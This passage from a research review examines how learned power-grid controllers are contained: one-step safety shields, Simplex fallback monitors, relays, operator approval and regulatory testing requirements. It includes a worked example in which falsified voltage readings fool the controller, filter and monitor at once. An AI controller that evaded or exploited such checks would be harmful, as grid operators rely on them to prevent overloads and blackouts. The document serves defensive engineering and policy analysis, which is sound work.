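Most successful L2RPN entries already simulate a few candidate actions and choose the best. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (Malik, 2026) describes a program, called a shield, that simulates the proposed action one step ahead and rejects it if any line would exceed 98% of its limit.

Malik tested this on the 14-bus grid with forced line outages, in 20 runs of up to 200 steps (almost 17 hours) each. A learned controller survived 50 steps on average without the shield and 158 with it. A second controller, which chose from a small set of switching actions, survived all 200 steps with the shield. The shield overrode the first controller about 24 times per run and the second once every four runs, so it probably contributed little to the second controller's success. Malik does not report how the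 second controller handled these outages without the shield.

The shield did not keep the lines within their limits either. With the first controller, the highest loading averaged 1.14. According to the paper's appendix, the shield replaces a rejected action with doing nothing, which does not help when an outage has already overloaded a line. Elsewhere the paper describes a search for the nearest safe action, which would be better if such an action exists. Malik also acknowledges that looking one step ahead can miss an overload that develops later.

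A test on a larger grid provides little evidence about the shield, because all four versions of the controller, including the two without the shield, survived the full 200 steps.

### Falling back to a simpler controller

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes a design called Simplex, which combines a high-performance controller, a backup controller and a monitor. When the system approaches a safety limit, the monitor must switch to the backup early enough for it to prevent a violation. If the main controller can raise the voltage by 0.01 in one step, and the voltage rises by another 0.01 before the backup takes effect, the monitor must switch at 1.03 or below to keep the voltage within a limit of 1.05.

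Damare, Roy and colleagues (2022), in *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids*, applied this to a microgrid controlled by a neural network trained with reinforcement learning. They proved the backup controller safe and derived the switching rule automatically from that proof. In a detailed real-time simulation, the microgrid stayed safe even when they attacked the neural network, and the rule did not switch to the backup too readily. This is the most direct evidence that a conventional safeguard can contain a compromised learned controller, though a microgrid is much smaller than a transmission grid.

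A backup controller proven safe in advance may not be available for a larger system. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) showed in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* that checks during operation can replace that proof. In their case studies of groups of robots and F-16 aircraft, the design prevented collisions even though the controllers sometimes issued unsafe commands.

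Choosing a backup for transmission switching is difficult because doing nothing failed in most of Krame Kadurha and colleagues' scenarios. Their search program might be a better backup, but the evidence for it comes from tests, not a proof. Xie finds that research on fallback, verification and run-time checks remains fragmented and rarely connects to the security studies that operators already use.

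### Protection relays and operator approval

A protection relay measures the current on its own line and disconnects the line if the current stays too high for too long. It does not use the state estimate, so false data in the control centre cannot affect it. But it is designed to protect equipment, and its disconnections can spread an outage, as similar protection did in the Iberian blackout. Attackers can also target relays, as they did in Poland.

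An operator who approves each action can use information that the controller lacks, such as a phone call from a maintenance crew. But approval takes time, and an overloaded line may disconnect within minutes. Xie also warns that operators who rely too much on recommendations they cannot understand may lose track of the state of the grid, while those who trust them too little may reject good advice. Planting bad recommendations and recording how often operators approve them would show how much protection their approval provides.

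### When the check receives the same false data

In the voltage example, suppose the true voltage is already 1.05, but an attacker makes it appear to be 0.98. The controller proposes adding 3 kilovars. The false reading gives a margin of 0.07, so the filter would allow up to 7 kilovars and leaves the proposal unchanged. A simulation that starts from 0.98 predicts a harmless 0.995, so the monitor does not switch to the backup. The operator's screen shows a normal voltage while the real voltage rises to 1.065.

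More checks of this kind do not help much, because they all fail together when they depend on the same false reading or wrong grid model.

At least one check therefore needs its own source of information. This could be a protected meter with a separate connection, or a local device that blocks any command to raise the voltage when its own reading is above 1.04. The filter could also widen the range of voltages it treats as plausible when a false-data detector raises an alarm.

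### Hardening the controller or confining it

Adversarial or certified training makes the controller itself more robust, while filters, simulations and fallback rules limit its actions. Limiting actions has the advantage that it doesn't depend on how the neural network works, so engineers can retrain or replace the network and keep the same filter. A proof about the old network may not hold for the new one. Adversarial training has also shown protection mainly against the kinds of attack used in training and testing.

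Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2025) argue in *Assured Autonomy* that the more freedom an automated system has, the more it needs explicit limits, monitoring, fallback rules and a named person who takes over when something goes wrong. Their article is conceptual, mainly about generative AI, and presents no measurements. Damare and colleagues' microgrid is better evidence for this kind of confinement.

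Restricting a bad controller's actions cannot make it a good controller. Malik's first controller still failed after 158 steps on average, even though about 24 of its actions were vetoed per run. A filter that looks only one step ahead also cannot save battery charge for the evening or keep capacity free for the next outage, so those decisions depend on the controller.

Hardening also has an advantage when the data is false. Chung and Zhang's PGD-trained voltage controller had no violations under their attacks, even though its voltage readings were almost useless. A filter relying on the same readings would have offered little protection.

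The better investment therefore depends on whether the operator can give the check its own measurements. In a transmission substation with relays and many meters, this is feasible, and confinement should come first because it protects against both bad decisions and false data. In a local grid like the one Hoppe and colleagues studied, with meters at only a tenth of the buses, there may be no second reading to compare, so the controller's own ability to cope with false data matters much more.

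## What do regulators and test laboratories ask for?

Grid operators' binding duties mostly concern the grid itself, the security of its computers and the skills of its staff. Neither the EU's AI Act nor North America's reliability standards currently require an operator to test a learned controller against adversarial inputs or to fit it with a run-time check. The AI Act will add requirements for some controllers from December 2027. For now, government agencies offer voluntary guidance, and a few public laboratories have begun to build tests.

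### Which controllers the AI Act covers

The EU's 2024 AI Act places its main requirements on systems it classifies as high-risk. One high-risk category covers safety components used to manage and operate critical infrastructure, including the electricity supply. Whether a learned controller belongs in this category depends on the meaning of "safety component".

The EU narrowed that term in July 2026. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a component qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. A system that solely optimises performance or efficiency qualifies only if its failure would endanger health and safety.

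A developer could present a switching controller as a way to lower congestion costs, which is optimisation, or as a way to keep an overloaded line from overheating, which is protection. The purpose the developer states affects whether the system falls into the category, but a controller whose failure would be dangerous falls into it regardless of that purpose.

The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) limit the category to systems that directly protect the physical integrity of the infrastructure, and exclude tools that only support, inform or optimise. According to the law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), under the draft a system also counts as high-risk only if the company using it is an officially designated "critical entity". The same program could therefore be high-risk at one network company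 and not at another.

The Commission's information site gives examples for electricity in AI Act Service Desk's *Critical Infrastructure*:

| Use of AI | High-risk in the draft? |
|---|---|
| Detecting anomalies in grid data to support decisions on load distribution, stability or shutdown | Yes |
| Protecting sites with cameras, radar and drone controls | Yes |
| Warning the control room of a likely outage | No |
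| Flagging anomalies in grid data for an operator to check | No |
| Assisting staff with recommendations and consumption forecasts | No |
| Forecasting imbalances between generation and demand | No |
| Watching the grid's communication networks for cyberattacks | No |

The first and fourth examples describe almost the same program, and a single control-room tool could easily do both jobs. The final guidelines would need to separate them more clearly.

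An assistant that recommends switching actions to a dispatcher is not on the list, but the draft suggests that it would usually not count as high-risk. The outage warning is not high-risk because it does not act by itself and is only one of several precautions. A controller that switches lines without waiting for a person is closer to a system that adjusts traffic lights, which the draft classifies as high-risk. The controller's developer could still argue that protection relays handle the safety function separately.

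The Commission supports its view of the outage warning by noting that a wrong warning does not create an outage. This is true of false alarms, but falsified readings could also prevent the tool from issuing a warning, or mislead both an assistant and the dispatcher who checks its advice. Tjhay and colleagues designed their robustness test with the AI Act in mind, but the kind of assistant they tested may fall outside the Act's high-risk requirements.

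### What Article 15 will require

Article 15 of the Act requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their working life. Developers must state in the instructions the level of accuracy and the metric they used. The system must also be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, whether in the system itself or in its surroundings. The article mentions backup and fail-safe plans as ways to do this, so a developer could rely partly on a conventional fallback controller.

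Under the cybersecurity part, developers must take suitable measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning, tampering with pre-trained components, and inputs designed to make a model err. False data injection is clearly covered. An attack that disconnects a line is harder to classify, because the controller's readings and software may both be intact. Developers would probably have to treat the lost line as a fault in the controller's surroundings.

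Article 15 sets no minimum score. European standards bodies are supposed to supply the technical detail in harmonised standards, and a developer who follows one is presumed to comply. The October 2026 update of European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) reports that these bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first standard for high-risk systems in October 2026, but it covers the developer's quality management. The others are still in development.

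The July 2026 amendments left Article 15 unchanged but added another way to meet its cybersecurity requirements. A high-risk system now counts as meeting them if it satisfies the relevant conditions of the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products. The developer must still show that the system is accurate and robust. For critical infrastructure, the developer carries out this assessment itself, without an outside certifier.

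### What applies now

The amendments moved the start of these requirements for critical infrastructure from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. AI systems that are high-risk because they form part of regulated products have until 2 August 2028. A system already in service on the starting date is exempt until its design changes significantly. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

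An operator could therefore install a controller in November 2027 and use it for years without meeting Article 15. Retraining makes the exemption less certain. A retrained neural network may have the same design but choose different actions, so operators will need to know whether regulators regard that as a significant change.

The AI Act already requires every company that uses AI to take measures to support its staff's understanding of the technology. Since July, the law has stated that companies need not guarantee any particular level of knowledge. The EU's 2017 rules for operating transmission grids require operators to study the loss of components, regardless of whether a person or a program chose the current switching arrangement.

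### A standard for neural networks

The international standard ISO/IEC 24029-2 (2023) describes how to assess neural networks with formal methods, such as the verifiers discussed earlier. It covers properties including stability, sensitivity and reachability.

For a controller, stability can mean that

π(ŝ) = π(s) for every ŝ within a distance ε of s

where π(s) is the action it chooses after observing s. Sensitivity concerns how strongly the output responds to a change in the input. One way to measure it is the largest value of

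|f(ŝ) − f(s)| / |ŝ − s|

where f is the network's output. Reachability concerns whether a system that acts repeatedly in its environment can arrive at certain states, such as an overload.

Stability is a sensible requirement for a program that recognises road signs, because slightly different pixels should not change the answer, but a controller has to change its decision somewhere. If it should act at any loading above 0.95, then readings of 0.949 and 0.951 must lead to different decisions, and a correct controller will fail a stability test that spans the threshold. A controller that never acts would pass with perfect stability and zero sensitivity, even while a line overheats.

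Both properties also concern one decision at a time and do not show whether a changed decision does any harm. Reachability does cover the consequences, but it requires a model of the grid in addition to the neural network, and the calculation quickly becomes too large, as it did for Lin and colleagues' rover. The standard therefore suits a small voltage controller better than one that rearranges a transmission grid.

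ISO/IEC 24029-2 describes a method, so its users must decide which range of inputs to examine and what result is good enough. It is not one of the AI Act's published harmonised standards, so a system that follows it is not presumed to comply with the Act.

### North American reliability standards

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes the mandatory reliability standards for the United States and much of Canada. These standards mainly require tests of the grid. TPL-001 requires planners to simulate the loss of components and check the grid's performance. TOP-001 requires transmission operators to assess the running grid at least every 30 minutes. Under both standards, the grid must meet the same limits whether a person, an optimisation program or a neural network chose the switching actions.

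This keeps the operator responsible for the result and avoids separate rules for every kind of software. But a violation may become visible only after the controller has acted. A controller that decides every five minutes could act six times between two assessments made at the minimum rate.

Among other NERC standards, PER-003 requires certified staff in the control room, and the Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards protect important computer systems against intruders. CIP-010 requires operators to track software changes and, for the most critical systems, to test before use whether a change weakens the security controls. A retrained neural network could pass this test and still choose worse switching actions than before. *AI in the Control Room*, an article by HSI, which sells products in this area, says that the CIP standards were not written with self-learning or frequently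 updated systems in mind.

NERC has also published a white paper on machine learning in real-time operations. According to the American Public Power Association, which represents publicly owned utilities, the paper describes a "tremendous amount of research" and a grid that is becoming more complex. NERC's earlier *Comments of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation*, written for the US Department of Energy after an October 2023 executive order on AI, focused on AI's possible benefits for reliability. Neither document is a reliability standard, so neither requires anyone to test controllers.

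### Joint guidance from nine agencies

The most specific official advice is *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US agency CISA wrote with eight other bodies from the United States, Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. Operational technology means the computers that control physical equipment. The guidance is voluntary and has four principles: understand AI, consider whether it suits the task, establish governance and testing, and build in oversight and failsafes.

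The second principle includes asking whether an established technology already meets the need. The NSA (2025), which co-wrote the guidance, summarises the advice as using AI only when clear benefits outweigh the risks. This condition is hard to meet for transmission switching, because a learned controller would have to improve on search programs like the one by Krame Kadurha and colleagues.

CISA and its co-authors recommend testing first in simple simulations, which can be repeated quickly, and then on realistic equipment that is not in service, including in hardware-in-the-loop tests. The system should go into live operation for further tests only after enough of this earlier testing. Operators should keep checking it there, because its accuracy may decline as conditions change. They should also attack their own systems regularly and add adversarial inputs and data poisoning to the threats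 they plan for.

The guidance advises operators to limit AI's active control of equipment when no person is involved, since a problem can grow before anyone notices. It also recommends comparing the AI's output with other sensors, which helps avoid a check that relies on the same false reading as the controller. It says large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". That would rule out letting the language-model agents tested on grid studies decide on emergency actions, but they could still help prepare a study.

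Operators should know how many false alarms a system gives for each real one. For example, if one in 10,000 sets of grid readings is false, a detector that catches 95% of false sets and flags 4% of normal ones will raise about 400 false alarms for every real one. Staff may soon ignore the alarms.

CISA and its co-authors tell operators to set thresholds at which the AI system falls back to conventional automation or manual control. Operators should also plan how to bypass the AI during an incident and make sure staff keep the skills to run equipment without it. The guidance leaves the thresholds to each operator. The only performance targets in the guidance, such as a 25% reduction in downtime, come from an invented example about generator maintenance.

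### Who tests in practice

Idaho National Laboratory runs an initiative called Testing for AI Grid Resilience. It will be a voluntary programme modelled on an earlier one that examines industrial control systems for security weaknesses (Huffman 2025, *TAIGR*). The Department of Energy funds a related project, AMARANTH, to study the safety and resilience of AI in grid operation. The laboratory wants to examine risks such as plausible but wrong recommendations and attacks that manipulate data or models.

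Its main advantage is a full-scale test grid that can operate at up to 138 kilovolts. Researchers can use it to check whether a real relay trips earlier than in the simulation, or whether a device responds late to a command. The test grid cannot reproduce the thousands of substations in a national grid, so researchers would still need simulations to study how an outage spreads. Huffman's August 2025 account describes a first workshop and plans for test procedures, but no test results.

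Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory offers the Mjölnir AI Testbed, a software platform where utilities and suppliers can upload their models. The Department of Energy's *CESER and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory Launch AI Testbed* (2026) says that users can run several kinds of adversarial tests, see how these affect energy applications and compare models. The platform also estimates how likely a model is to leak sensitive data.

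Testing every model on one platform makes the results easier to compare than those in the published research, provided the attacks have the same perturbation budget and are strong enough for each model. The launch announcement gives no model scores and does not define an acceptable level of robustness.

Germany's CyberStress project ran from May 2023 to April 2026 and tested the grid's ability to withstand cyberattacks, with or without AI. emergenCITY's *CyberStress* describes a method based on the European Central Bank's stress tests for the financial sector. The method uses models to simulate an attack, find critical weaknesses and estimate the effect on connected energy systems. The partners included TU Darmstadt and the local network operator e-netz Südhessen. The federal network regulator and the transmission operator Amprion were associate partners.

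The project focused on powerful devices that grid operators do not control, such as charging stations for electric cars. If an attacker switched on 32,000 chargers of 11 kilowatts at once, demand would jump by about 350 megawatts, about the same as the first loss of generation in the Iberian blackout. A learned controller would receive accurate readings but might never have trained on such a sudden change. Most stress tests for learned controllers omit this kind of attack.

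The researchers also installed a demonstrator in a working substation, where an algorithm monitors power flows for anomalies that could indicate an attack. This is closer to real operation than most of the published studies, though the algorithm detects attacks and does not choose grid actions. emergenCITY reports no detection or false-alarm rates. At the end of the project, the researchers gave the regulator recommendations for establishing such stress tests within the legal framework, but emergenCITY's summary does not list the recommendations.

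### Should there be a numerical pass mark?

None of these laws, standards and test programmes sets a numerical pass mark for a learned controller. NERC's standards contain numbers, but these apply to the grid and its operation. Article 15 will require developers to publish accuracy figures but sets no minimum.

Operators and critics have said little in public about whether regulators should go further. Scott Aaronson of the Edison Electric Institute, which represents US electric companies, told Huffman that TAIGR was "an essential part of the process" of understanding the benefits and risks. His comment supports testing but does not endorse a particular threshold. According to Huffman, many suppliers at the workshop acknowledged that they had no systematic way to evaluate the risks, and without an agreed method a score of 95% would mean something different for each product.

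Saman Zonouz, who studies attacks on power systems, argues in Georgia Tech's *GT Cybersecurity Expert Helping to Chart the Future of AI* (2026) that the goal should be a grid that keeps operating safely when an AI system fails or an attacker takes it over, because no AI system will be immune to both. A test based on this idea could replace the controller's output with the most harmful actions it has permission to take, then measure whether customers lose power. The result would not depend on how well an attacker falsifies the readings.

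A fixed pass mark would let regulators reject poor products, but it would encourage developers to tune their controllers to the test, as Krame Kadurha and colleagues did in the L2RPN challenge. A mark suited to a well-measured transmission grid could also be impossible to reach on a local grid with few meters.

Banks had to meet a minimum capital ratio to pass the European stress tests in 2014. The tests have had no pass mark since 2016, and supervisors use the results to help decide how much capital each bank should hold. A grid regulator could likewise require all operators to run the same scenarios. It could change some of the scenarios each year and use the results to decide which actions a controller may take without human approval.
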